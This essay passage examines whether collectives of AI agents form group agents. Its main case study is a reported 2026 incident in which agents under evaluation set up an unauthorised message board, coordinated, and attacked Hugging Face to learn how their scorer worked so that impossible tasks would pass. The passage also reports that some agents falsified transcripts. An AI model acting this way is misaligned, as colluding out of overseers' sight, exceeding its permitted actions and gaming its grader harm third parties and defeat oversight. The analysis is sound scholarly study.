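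A convention can use meaningful labels without expressing a belief. Suppose agents label a patch "safe" or "unsafe" and earn points only for matching their partners. They will probably agree on a label, but their choice needn't have anything to do with the patch. For the label to express a belief, it would have to change if the tests turned out differently, and the decision to release the patch would have to depend on it.

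Conventions can still be useful parts of a group agent. If every agent treats the word "veto" as a reason to stop, the group can use it to settle some disagreements, although the word is as arbitrary as M.

### The message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of these later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents worked together. OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, access to the messages and to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

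The collaboration began when some agents noticed signs of other agents' activity in their shared storage, and one of them set up the board. Within hours it had more than 50 participants.

The group did not stay completely leaderless. One agent became an important coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods. It deliberately delegated work, and other coordinators became more active as the attack got under way. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes leadership on the board as a function that the agents' interactions produced, not a single source of authority. If this is right, an investigator could not have predicted what the group would do by studying one leader's goals, though that might work for Anthropic's research system.

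The agents' common aim is fairly clear. Many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they wanted the program that scored their work to pass them anyway. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But a common aim can be many individual aims that coincide, as when everyone on a street is hurrying to the same station. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is better evidence of a group goal. This evidence is weaker if those agents believed they had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left, and one message argued that its recipient had no score to lose.

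The agents thought the scorer would check how they had arrived at their answers. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents spent much of their work over several days trying to get round an obstacle that didn't exist. It is hard to explain this work without mentioning that false belief. It is less clear whether the group held the belief, as well as many of its agents. If it did, good evidence against the belief from any one agent should have changed what the others worked on. We can't tell from the published record whether that would have happened.

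The system showed plenty of purposive flexibility. The agents tried several approaches to the same end at once, and when one looked promising, hundreds moved over to it. METR thinks the agents together achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. Some of this flexibility probably belonged to the individual models, but the board clearly added knowledge of what others had already tried and a supply of agents to try the next thing.

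The collective also had some rules. The agents used words such as "hold", "veto", "owner" and "stop" to avoid interfering with each other's work. Unlike the letters in the naming game, these conventions met one of a group agent's needs by helping to settle who could use a shared tool. It is doubtful that they could also settle what the group should aim at, and METR reports that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Grinbaum sees no unified procedure for making decisions and calls the collective "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

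Grinbaum puts more weight on the fact that the collective outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a successor, and newcomers took up existing projects and conventions. A further test of this might have come early on July 12, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, for reasons METR doesn't know. These included the runs of all the central coordinators of the attack that METR had identified. Work on the attack then fell sharply.

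The decline could mean that the goal had depended on the coordinators. But many other agents disappeared too, and METR thinks that a lack of useful results also contributed. We therefore can't learn much from the decline about how stable the group's goal was.

The agents did better on acquiescence than those in most of the experiments described earlier. They could describe what others on the board needed from them, and they took on assignments and passed parts of them to other agents. One reasoned that "We should obey collective", hesitated, and decided to keep its commitment after another agent reminded it. Over 90% of the 533 agents METR counted as active on the board joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their tasks. Agents could refuse, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum page on the investigation, quotes a passage about one that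 judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

Near-unanimity among agents that run on a few models is much less impressive than it would be among 533 people. The agents' written reasoning also may not show what caused their behaviour, and Grinbaum treats it only as a record of the reasons they gave.

The record has other gaps. METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", and they found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded events after July 13 and the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

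Such questions matter most for group agency. An investigator who could safely rerun the incident might remove the coordinators before the attack, or have an ordinary agent veto it. If new coordinators took over the same project, or the veto stopped the attack, the case for a group agent would be much stronger. From what METR has published, the board was better organised than the bathers but had nothing as settled as the lifeguard service's rules.

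### Automated corporations

In *From AGI to ASI*, researchers at Google DeepMind make the more ambitious claim that AI agents could form group agents such as automated corporations, either because people design them or because they develop out of markets. They treat large collectives of agents as one of four routes to a system more capable than large human organisations.

Part of their argument is that there could be many more AI agents. They estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times as good for its price, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together this multiplies effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If that continued for ten years, people could run ten billion agents for every one they can run now. The rest of the argument is about organisation. Human groups outperform individuals because their members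 work in parallel and specialise, and specialisation frees resources that a group can use to grow and specialise further.

The researchers base the first part on measured trends, though it is a large assumption that these will continue for another decade, and they stress the uncertainty. For the second part, they rely mainly on human history. They acknowledge that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, that the gains often come from working in parallel, and that it is an open question how far copies of one model can achieve synergy. Gains from parallel work, such as those of Anthropic's research system, are weak evidence of a group agent.

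A designed corporation seems quite feasible, since a developer can write its charter, assign its roles and keep its records. In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated office where agents observe events, discuss options and make strategic decisions for a firm in a simulated market. They report that the agents coordinated across roles and adapted their decisions to market feedback. Both a group agent and a few capable employees with no settled way of resolving their disagreements would be expected to do this. Zeng and colleagues present a self-running company as a goal, and the simulator as a source of the data needed to train agents for it.

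The route through markets is more speculative, because it requires agents that trade with each other to become parts of one organisation. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because hiring someone and giving them instructions often costs less than finding a contractor and negotiating and enforcing a contract for each job. If AI agents can negotiate a contract in seconds, this reason for forming firms is weaker, and markets of AI agents might contain fewer corporations than ours do. The agents might still form lasting organisations for other reasons, for instance because they trust partners whose records they can inspect.

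The message board is more direct evidence that AI agents can organise themselves without a designer. In only a few days, the agents developed roles, rules and a way of handing work to successors. A common problem and a place to write brought them together, rather than trade.
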